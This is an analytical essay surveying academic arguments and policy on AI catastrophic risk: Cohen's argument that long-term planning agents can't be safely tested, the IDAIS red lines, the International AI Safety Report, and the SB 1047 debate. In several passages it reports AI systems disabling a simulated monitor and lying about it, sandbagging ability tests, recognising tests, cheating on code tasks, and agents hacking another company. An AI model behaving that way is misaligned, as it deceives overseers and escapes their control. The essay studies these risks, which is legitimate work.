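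The authors also wanted strict rules to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and to relax if progress slows. This is a clever way to win over people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, since anyone who expects slow progress should expect the strictest rules never to apply. But somebody has to notice when AI has reached those levels, and the authors wrote that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. They recommended large safety margins, which means applying the rules early, and a sceptic would probably like that less.

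When the first version came out, TIME reported that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the policies most popular in a survey of experts that May. The difference was who proposed them. Russell told the magazine that he and his co-authors wanted to be "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". They disclosed some business ties. Clune advised Google DeepMind, Song ran a company called Oasis Labs, Abbeel and Darrell had co-founded companies, and Dragan joined Google DeepMind after they had written the paper. Those ties seem unlikely to have biased them towards the proposals, several of which would cost AI companies money.

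### Agents that nobody can safely test

A company can make a safety case only if it can find evidence that its system is safe. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), also published in *Science*, argued in April 2024 that nobody could get such evidence for one kind of system by testing it. Michael Cohen was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, and his four co-authors included Russell, Bengio and Gillian Hadfield.

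They were concerned with long-term planning agents. These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train an agent to maximise a reward over a long period, and it becomes a much better planner than people.
2. People might at some point withhold the reward, so the agent would gain by taking control of it and stopping anyone from interfering.
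3. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape is dangerous, because it might succeed.
4. If the opportunity is fake and the agent realises this, it will behave well until people deploy it.
5. Testing is therefore unlikely to reveal the danger, so nobody should be allowed to build such an agent above a certain level of capability.

The second step resembles Russell's coffee robot example. Cohen added on a Center for AI Policy podcast that the chance of interference never quite reaches zero, so the agent can always gain by using more energy to reduce it further. In his view, human extinction would be a likely side effect.

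The main new idea is the dilemma about testing. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being dangerous, safe agents always pass the test, and a dangerous agent that doesn't recognise the test passes 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the agent is dangerous falls to about 5%. If a dangerous agent recognises the test 90% of the time and then always behaves well, it passes 90.5% of the time. The chance of danger after a pass is then still about 48%, so the test is almost worthless even though the results look just as good.

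Cohen warned on the podcast that tricking agents in tests might work for years and produce hundreds of papers, then fail as soon as an agent could detect the trick. That is a strong reason not to rely on behaviour alone. But engineers might find other evidence, such as by examining a model's internal workings or proving properties of its design. Cohen accepted this and said governments should relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe.

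It is less clear which systems the ban would cover. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as an "unholy hybrid" whose strength came mostly from imitating human text, with fairly weak reinforcement learning added. He would exempt pure imitators because they choose actions about as well as the people they imitate. He also thought developers could build an agent that worked in a sealed room and pursued only the reward it received before the door opened, though he admitted this would be inconvenient for business. Since then, companies have instead used more reinforcement learning to train agents for longer tasks.

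The second step is also open to doubt, because an agent trained to maximise reward may not end up with reward as its goal, just as the program in the CoinRun experiment did not end up with the coin as its goal. This makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict than Cohen's argument implies, but it doesn't make a highly capable agent safe, since the agent might have some other bad goal.

A law would also need a measurable limit. Cohen suggested lists of dangerous abilities and, as a crude substitute, the amount of computation used in training. In the 2025 paper *Position*, Osogami objects that limits on training computation miss agents that gain their ability from computation while running, and proposes regulating the sequences of actions that agents take on their own. Cohen conceded that any boundary would cover some harmless systems, but he thought waiting for a better one was too risky.

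Cohen and colleagues therefore argue much more convincingly against trusting tests than for the ban they propose. The following year, Cohen worked with Bengio and others on Scientist AI, which avoids the problem by having no long-term goals.

### Limits agreed with Chinese scientists

A ban on AI agents in one country would do little good if companies elsewhere built them. In October 2023 Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The meeting's statement, IDAIS (2023), called for mandatory registration, outside audits and procedures for shutting down unsafe systems immediately. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, quotes him in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* as saying that developers who can't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

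The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the most specific limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- No AI system should have the ability to copy itself, or to make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and assist.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
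- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The Chinese academics who signed were Yao, Zhang and Xue of Tsinghua, Huang Tiejun and Yang Yaodong of Peking University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists others who signed later statements, including Tang Jie, Xu Wei and He Tianxing of Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong of Fudan University. Xue and Gao study governance, so they are not AI faculty. Tang was also chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a company that develops language models.

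To enforce the limits, the signers wanted governments to register large training runs. They also wanted a country's AI products admitted to world markets only if an international audit found its rules strict enough, which would give governments a commercial reason to comply. But the limits use words such as "unduly" and "substantially", so whoever writes the tests would have to make the hardest decisions. Three of the limits also prohibit an ability even if the system never uses it. This is safer than waiting for harm, but it raises Cohen's problem again, because regulators would have to establish what a system can do even if it hides some of its abilities from them.

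*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the limits. The officials were speaking at a private meeting, so their enthusiasm commits their government to very little. The dialogues are better evidence that some prominent Chinese researchers share the worry than that the government will act on it, though the organisers chose whom to invite.

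They are also not independent of the *Science* plan. Eight of its authors signed the Beijing statement, and both groups asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety.

In Venice in September 2024, the participants called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for international agreements on responding to AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they said that some AI systems already deceived people. They also wanted an international body to help verify compliance with red lines.

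The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, was mostly about misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signers expected groups with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. This forecast is specific enough to check by the middle of 2027. The signers also mentioned loss of control as a later danger, and said the cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it.

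### The International AI Safety Report

The dialogues bring together people who are already worried, but governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, wanted a broader assessment of the evidence. This became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. According to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people drafted the text, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. Three groups then commented on a combined draft: a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society.

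The writers made no policy recommendations. They decided which comments to accept, so governments had less power over the text than they have over the main summaries of the UN's climate panel, which they approve line by line. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the text. The senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and Yao, but also Arvind Narayanan, who thinks nobody can put a meaningful probability on extinction from AI. The writers included Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor and the much more pessimistic David Duvenaud.

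Bengio and colleagues count something as loss of control only if regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They left out most of the slow loss of influence that Duvenaud and Krueger describe. Three things would have to be true for the faster kind to happen:

1. AI systems have the abilities they need, such as deceiving people, making long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down.
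2. They tend to use those abilities against people, because someone told them to or because they have the wrong goals.
3. People deploy them where they can do serious damage, for instance with access to cloud computing or the power grid.

The authors judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but showed early signs of them. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also regularly recognised that they were being tested, the ability Cohen's argument depends on.

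There was also contrary evidence. Agents lost track of long tasks and failed at important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. The first experiment is also a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests, because its instructions said "at all costs". But the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

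All of this comes from research published before December 2025, and some of it is out of date. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did far more than disable a simulated monitor.

In their report, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect AI never to gain the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will deploy it. They give no probability of their own and don't estimate how many experts hold each view. The report is therefore good evidence that informed people disagree, and why, but it doesn't show which side is larger.

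They also reported some steps towards the *Science* plan. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. A few jurisdictions had begun to require some safety practices, though most practices remained voluntary.

### SB 1047 divides the professors

California nearly went further in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for severe risks and take reasonable precautions. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* explains that a developer would have had to pay damages only if all of these were true:

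- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties, $500 million in damage from something such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an equally grave harm.
- Training it took more than $100 million and 10^26 calculations, which was more than any model then in existence.
- A search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have enabled the same harm.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

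On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not need permission to train or release a model.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose ImageNet dataset helped start the deep learning boom, had opposed the bill in Fortune the day before. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and would harm open-source and academic research. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that the bill was a "light touch and measured first step".

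The academics' letter followed in early September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Later that month, another letter, titled *Open Letter*, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Both letters had signers from Berkeley and Stanford.

| | Supported SB 1047 | Opposed SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Stuart Russell, Bin Yu, Hany Farid, AnnaLee Saxenian | Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez, Matei Zaharia |
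| Stanford | Paul Edwards | Fei-Fei Li (in her article), Surya Ganguli |
| Elsewhere (examples) | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bart Selman, Max Tegmark, Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Yann LeCun, Julian Togelius, William Wang |

Edwards co-directed the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative but is not AI faculty, so no Stanford AI professor signed the academics' letter in support. Most of the 228 people who asked for a veto were company founders, investors and engineers, so the total is a poor measure of academic opinion. Stoica and Zaharia listed only their Berkeley posts, though they had also co-founded Databricks, which had released an open model that year.

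The opposing professors mostly wanted to protect open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill open-source development, which he considered essential for research, including on AI safety. Ganguli wanted the state to instead regulate how people use AI. Wang, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, feared that the bill would divert resources from teaching and research.

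Few if any university laboratories could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would hardly have applied to them directly. The concern was that companies such as Meta would stop publishing the models that academics study. That concern was reasonable. If a company sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay $2 billion in damages, its expected cost is $2 million. A company that sells access to its model can easily cover that, but one that gives the model away may decide not to release it.

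The supporters answered that nobody can take back a model's weights after releasing them, so companies should hesitate if the risk is serious. They also asked how regulating uses would stop a terrorist who ignored the rules. Cohen, who signed the academics' letter, compared open models to dangerous viruses, which scientists study in sealed laboratories without releasing them. His comparison is a good argument for keeping the most dangerous models closed, but a much weaker one for closing the models that academics were using in 2024, which the bill did not cover.

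Bengio and colleagues also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not object to being held accountable for them. This argument is less convincing, because a company that expects no catastrophe still has to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers, and it can't be sure what a court will consider reasonable care.

A professor's position on SB 1047 is weak evidence of whether they fear extinction. Cohen himself said the bill was not really about loss of control. A professor could fear losing control of AI and still think the bill was badly written, and another could support it only out of concern about cyberattacks. Song, Dragan, Abbeel and Darrell, four of the five Berkeley researchers who co-wrote the *Science* plan, signed neither letter.

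### The veto, SB 53 and Congress

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered large, expensive models even when they were used for harmless things, but left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He asked Li, the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a group advising on another approach. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

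Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
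| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. The biggest change from SB 1047, which would have made companies responsible for the quality of their precautions, is that SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing. A company with a weak safety plan can comply if it publishes the plan and follows it, though outsiders can then see that the plan is weak.

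In their August letter, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell predicted that rejecting SB 1047 would look even more clearly mistaken within a year. The evidence is mixed. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This suggests that the tests were worth doing, but the companies ran them without SB 1047.

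The two camps agreed on some things. Li, Chayes, Cuéllar, Song and Stoica co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2025), which asks policymakers to help produce evidence about AI as well as use it. The paper suggests treating disagreement among experts as a reason to gather evidence faster. That would help with both disputes over SB 1047, which were about how dangerous the next models would be and how much the law would harm research.

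Hinton, Bengio and Russell also supported another California bill, SB 813, along with Gillian Hadfield and Lessig. It would have let the state approve independent bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. In their letter, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". SB 813 would have reduced companies' legal exposure, whereas SB 1047 would have increased it, so these professors seem to care more about effective checks on AI companies than about any particular legal method.

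Their requests to Congress go back at least to July 2023, when Bengio and Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell wanted a compulsory off switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and he wanted regulators to take rule-breaking systems off the market. His off-switch proposal would have covered the OpenAI agents that hacked another company three years later.

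Congress was still considering how to regulate advanced AI in 2026, and Hinton briefed senators that September. Warning senators about AI is not the same as endorsing a bill, and a professor's past support for licensing or liability does not reliably predict which federal bill they would back. Many of the disputes over SB 1047 were about details such as who pays for harm and which models a law covers, and Congress would have to settle those in a federal bill too.

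## Professors who disagree, and the replies, 2023 to 2026

The professors who opposed SB 1047 mostly objected to the bill itself. Others think the warnings behind it are mistaken, but for different reasons, so a reply to one may not answer another. Yann LeCun expects machines smarter than people and trusts engineers to make them safe, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that anyone is close to building them. Emily Bender thinks the subject distracts from harm that companies are already doing.

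### LeCun and the jet engine

In June 2023 LeCun, then at both New York University and Meta, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). That month he argued to Griffiths, who was about to moderate a debate on the question in Toronto, that making AI safe is an engineering problem like making turbojets safe. He said that nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, and that the design for human-level AI has not yet been invented.

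He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment where people can switch them off), and make them smarter step by step. If engineers couldn't make them safe, he expected that people wouldn't build them.

LeCun also repeated his argument from 2019 that machines won't want to dominate anyone unless somebody builds in that desire. He added that even among people, the smartest generally aren't the ones who want to lead. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence brings ambition. But Bengio, whom Griffiths interviewed for the same debate, was worried about machines like Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off because it has a task to finish, and LeCun's comparison with apes doesn't address that worry.

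LeCun had a safer design in mind, though he admitted that nobody had built it or knew whether it would work. He had described it in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In simplified form, the machine has a world model, f, which predicts what will happen if it takes a series of actions, a, starting from the present situation, s. It then chooses the actions that minimise

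T(f(s, a)) + G(f(s, a))

Here T measures how far the predicted outcome falls short of the task, and G is a penalty for breaking rules that engineers set in advance.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to clear a table, and T is the number of minutes it takes. One plan takes 2 minutes but swings a knife past a child, for which G adds 100. Another takes 3 minutes and breaks no rule. The totals are 102 and 3, so the robot chooses the slower plan. Because it checks each plan just before acting, nobody can get it to break the rule with a cleverly worded request, as people often can with a language model. But if the engineers forgot to include hot pans, the robot would choose a 1-minute plan that leaves one within the child's reach, because that plan's total is only 1.

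This is Russell's problem of the incomplete objective. LeCun answers that engineers will find the missing rules by building, testing and correcting, as they did with jet engines. That works when failures are small enough to survive and investigators can study what went wrong. But unlike an engine, an AI model can recognise a test and behave better because of it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models already recognise many of their tests, so engineers can't assume that a fault will show up before it matters.

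LeCun's claim that people will decline to build dangerous machines has held up less well. One of his examples was Project Orion, a 1950s US project to build a nuclear-powered rocket, which he said ended because it was too dangerous. A 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space did much to end it, so the example also shows governments stopping a technology by agreement. His own view of language models is a bigger problem for the claim. He told Griffiths that the type behind ChatGPT is "intrinsically unsafe" and would stay so however large it became, yet companies have since spent three years making such models more capable and selling them as agents.

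LeCun can reply that these models were never capable enough to threaten humanity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which tested his other assumption, that engineers would keep early systems safely in a sandbox. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he had "zero concerns" about the incident. He said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do.

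LeCun is probably right about the sandboxes. But Forlini also mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who named poor understanding of cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm, so someone could accept LeCun's diagnosis and be more worried. And if the agents broke into another company while doing what people had asked, they didn't need a wish to dominate in order to do it, which is Russell's point. LeCun argues that OpenAI could have prevented the incident, but his 2023 argument depends on companies actually preventing such incidents, even when the systems are much more capable.

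LeCun's conclusion hasn't changed since 2023, but some of his supporting claims have. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박지은, 2026). Those exceptions are large, because AI systems solved mathematical problems in 2026 that had been open for decades, and an agent needs skill with software to break into a computer. LeCun also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with calling them intrinsically unsafe.

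### Mitchell and the literal-minded machine

Melanie Mitchell, who has researched AI and human thought for about four decades, objects to the stories people use to explain the danger of AI. In Bengio's climate change example, a machine intelligent enough to outwit everyone designs a deadly virus because it doesn't understand that nobody wanted it to. Mitchell thinks a superintelligent machine would understand what people want, because understanding requests is a large part of intelligence.

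Mitchell had already debated Russell on a Munk Debates podcast in February 2021, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Russell's standard reply, which he also gave to Rodney Brooks, is that a machine can understand what people want and still not pursue it.

Language models have since provided some evidence on this. Mitchell was right that capable machines would understand ordinary requests. Any leading chatbot can explain why a person who wants a stable climate would object to a plague. But models don't always do what they understand the user to want. When METR found OpenAI's o3 cheating on a programming task in 2025, it asked the model ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and the model answered no every time.

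"Literal-minded" is therefore the wrong description of the danger, and people who worry about AI would do better to drop the stories that depend on it. It is not yet clear whether developers can train a system to act reliably on its understanding. Current models do so most of the time, which somewhat supports Mitchell, but a cheating rate that is tolerable in a chatbot may not be in a system that runs a power grid.

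Mitchell is also a useful critic of exaggerated evidence. In 2023 newspapers reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell looked into the case and told Griffiths that a person had been prompting the model throughout. The person suggested using the hiring site TaskRabbit and typed everything in, because the model couldn't access the web. The episode still showed that GPT-4 could compose a useful lie, but not that it had hired someone on its own initiative.

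In a March 2026 interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Melanie Mitchell said she had been surprised by how fast AI had taken off. She still thought language models lacked the world models that people use to deal with new situations. She also objected to describing AI systems as devious or scheming, because politicians were starting to believe such language and base policy on it.

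Her complaint about language is fair. David Krueger, for example, called AI agents "rogue" that same month in *Rogue AI is already here* (2026). But nothing important in the Hugging Face case depends on such words, because software that breaks into another company's computers is a problem whether or not it has anything resembling an intention.

Mitchell has moved a little on another point. In 2023 Griffiths asked her about a future in which people gradually hand their decisions to machines, and she saw no evidence for it. In 2026 she praised Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book for foreseeing that people would trust AI systems too much and give up control to them in harmful ways, and said his worries were still relevant. This is close to the first half of the argument that Krueger and David Duvenaud make in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though she was not endorsing a forecast of extinction.

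### The Munk Debate

Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on 22 June 2023, arguing against the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun thought machines would eventually surpass people but remain under control, while Mitchell thought they would stay well below human level for a long time. LeCun compared the risk of extinction from AI to that from an asteroid.

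Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out: a system could have the wrong goal, a person could use one to kill, or competition could push companies, armies and governments to let AI decide. Mitchell told Griffiths beforehand that only the second was plausible, and she doubted that AI would give a murderer much that existing technology didn't. She argued that an attack would have to get through all of society's many layers of institutions and technology. LeCun answered that the good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. He pointed out that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda.

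Bengio and Tegmark never showed that such defences would fail. But LeCun's example is an easy case for the defender, because a filter that misses one propaganda video in a hundred still does good by removing the other 99. Missing even one engineered virus in a hundred may mean the defence has failed altogether. The case for Mitchell's doubt about how much AI would help an attacker has also weakened since the debate, because several companies added safeguards against biological weapons to their models in 2025.

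Munk Debates decides the winner by how far the audience's vote moves. Before the debate, 67% agreed with the resolution, 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell, with a swing of 3 percentage points against the resolution. That would leave 64% in favour, but a figure of 61% also circulated after the debate, which would be a swing of 6 points.

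Neither number deserves much weight. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email, and it isn't clear how many did. If 500 people chosen at random had replied, the margin of error would have been about 4 points either way, larger than the official swing, and the people who did reply were not a random sample. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, which doesn't follow from a swing of 3 points. If 13% had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 10% had switched away from it, the swing would still have been 3 points.

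The sceptics won under the contest's rules, though most of the audience still disagreed with them. A stricter test of both speakers is to compare what they told Griffiths about AI's limits with what happened next.

| Claim in June 2023 | Speaker | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to get a top AI system to run for an hour without crashing | LeCun | Out of date |
| Better designs will replace autoregressive language models within five years | LeCun | Due by June 2028, but the leading models are still of this kind |
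| These models can't plan, and perhaps can't reason | LeCun | Wrong for mathematics and software, which LeCun now excepts from his claim that AI replays what people know |
| GPT-4 could not use the web or hire anyone in the CAPTCHA test | Mitchell | True of that test, but agents now use the web by themselves |
| AI will not replace every aspect of people's work and lives in the near future | Mitchell | Still holds |

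An autoregressive model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. LeCun's bet against such models is the most informative claim in the table because it has a deadline, now about eighteen months away.

Limits of this kind often belong to one product. Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* describes how ChatGPT, asked for a picture of a room without an elephant, drew one with an elephant and assured Mitchell that it hadn't. Narayanan explained that the chatbot passed requests to a separate image generator and couldn't see the result. In March 2025, OpenAI replaced that arrangement with a model that makes the images itself, so the mistake was little evidence of what the next system would do.

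### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru object to the warnings for reasons that do not depend on predicting what AI will do next. Gebru, who unlike Bender is not a professor, runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. She founded it after losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper she and Bender had written about large language models.

In March 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper together, replied to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They argued that the harm is happening now and comes from what people and companies do with automated systems. They listed exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few firms. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds hides the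 people responsible. By that reasoning, if a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, the useful questions are who sold the chatbot and who has to compensate her.

An essay in Undark suggests that companies give up much less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with harm they cause today. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the New York University psychologist Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. Marcus had signed the pause letter in 2023, so he does not oppose every call for caution.

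Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that one worry crowds out another in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. Each participant read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, covered its immediate effects, such as bias, or covered its benefits. Participants then said how worried they were about various risks.

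Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich. When Hoes announced the result, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as a sign that any bias she had was against people who warn of extinction, which makes a result in their favour a little more believable.

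The experiments seriously weaken the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or lost jobs, but they don't test everything Bender and Gebru said. Participants read a few headlines once, while the public has been seeing them for years. People can also worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, whereas a legislature has limited time and a safety institute has limited staff. A study of committee hearings, research grants or newspaper front pages would test Bender and Gebru's complaint more directly.

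Governments can shift their priorities away from the present harms of AI. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But fear of extinction doesn't obviously explain the change, because the government was moving towards crime and national security and away from the language of safety.

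The two camps disagree about which problem deserves more attention, but they want some of the same laws to hold companies accountable for what they sell. In their *Science* paper, Bengio and Hinton called for outside audits, incident reports and developer liability, which would help a wrongly accused job applicant as well as anyone worried about rogue machines.

In a 2021 paper, Bender and Gebru called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together bits of language according to how often they occur together, with no reference to meaning. Many readers took this to imply that such systems could never do much real intellectual work, but the mathematical work AI systems did in 2026 rules that out. The claim about meaning is philosophical and harder to refute. It is also less reassuring than people sometimes suppose, because a system that finds a security flaw is just as dangerous whether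 or not it understands what a computer is.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most complete alternative to the professors' warnings. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI matters a great deal, and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They reject treating AI as a separate species that might soon surpass people. They use "normal" to describe AI as it is, to predict how it will develop and to prescribe how people should treat it.

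Their argument depends on the time it takes to get from inventing a method to changing the world with it. Someone has to turn the method into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage has its own obstacles, such as training, regulation and the consequences of mistakes. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan writes that he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" as well.

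Slow adoption would give people time to notice trouble. A hospital won't let an AI system prescribe drugs unsupervised until the system has done well at something less dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at small tasks first, so nobody would give it more responsibility. They also expect people to control AI mostly with ordinary methods from computer security and engineering, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which don't require anyone to solve alignment first.

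They therefore want policies that help society absorb many kinds of shocks. They warn that drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For example, restricting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power in those companies and make a failure at any one of them more serious.

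A calculation shows why this doesn't settle the matter for the other side. Let q be the probability that AI becomes superintelligent and very hard to control. Suppose a ban does society 1 unit of harm if AI is normal and prevents L units of harm if it isn't. The ban is worthwhile when qL is greater than 1 − q, so L must be more than 9 if q is 10%, and more than 99 if q is 1%. Someone who thinks a superintelligent AI would kill everyone will support the ban even if q is quite small. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody has a sound way to estimate q, so the formula can't be used. They prefer measures that are useful in either case, such as incident reporting and better defences for essential systems. These are sensible, but a company still has to decide whether to train its next model, and going ahead also depends on a guess about q.

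In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will have made the labour market unrecognisable by 2035. But she thinks a more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* questions how much control humans would keep in a future Narayanan described in an interview, where human chief executives hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. If the executives only pass on what the machine recommends, they keep little of the control that was supposed to make the technology normal.

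The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In October, Michael Jordan of Berkeley, who also rejects the warnings, said that many companies were only beginning to build AI into their work. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict such slow adoption more than three years after ChatGPT. Hugging Face also survived the July attack, the sort of single, recoverable breach they want society to be ready for.

But the attack began inside OpenAI during a test, before adoption had begun. The largest gap in their case is that customers, regulators and cautious hospitals can slow the spread of a product, but not a company's use of its newest model in its own laboratory, where the model may already be writing the code for its successor. If the danger comes from inside the laboratory, slow adoption elsewhere delays it very little.

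Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted part of this. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several of their best-known opponents, including Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving within a few years. The two sides agreed that an AI system able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, that alignment is unsolved, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad. They still disagree about how likely such a system is in the near future. This dispute is narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests, and events over the next several years should largely settle it.

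### Sceptics at Berkeley

Berkeley is home to Russell's centre and to some firm critics of his concerns. Jordan, an emeritus professor there who now works at the French research institute Inria, is one of the most influential researchers in machine learning. He has complained since 2019 that the term "artificial intelligence" encourages fantasy, and he studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon. For example, an AI system that recommends restaurants may send everybody to the same one. Preventing that takes something like a market, and a more intelligent recommender might not help.

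In an October 2026 interview, Jordan called superintelligence a "science-fiction term" (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He did not object to people discussing it in private, but thought it very harmful as the dominant way of talking about AI. He also rejected every step of Hinton's argument about digital copies. As Jordan summarized it, the argument begins with the belief that researchers have worked out how the brain works and ends with exponential growth into a superintelligence.

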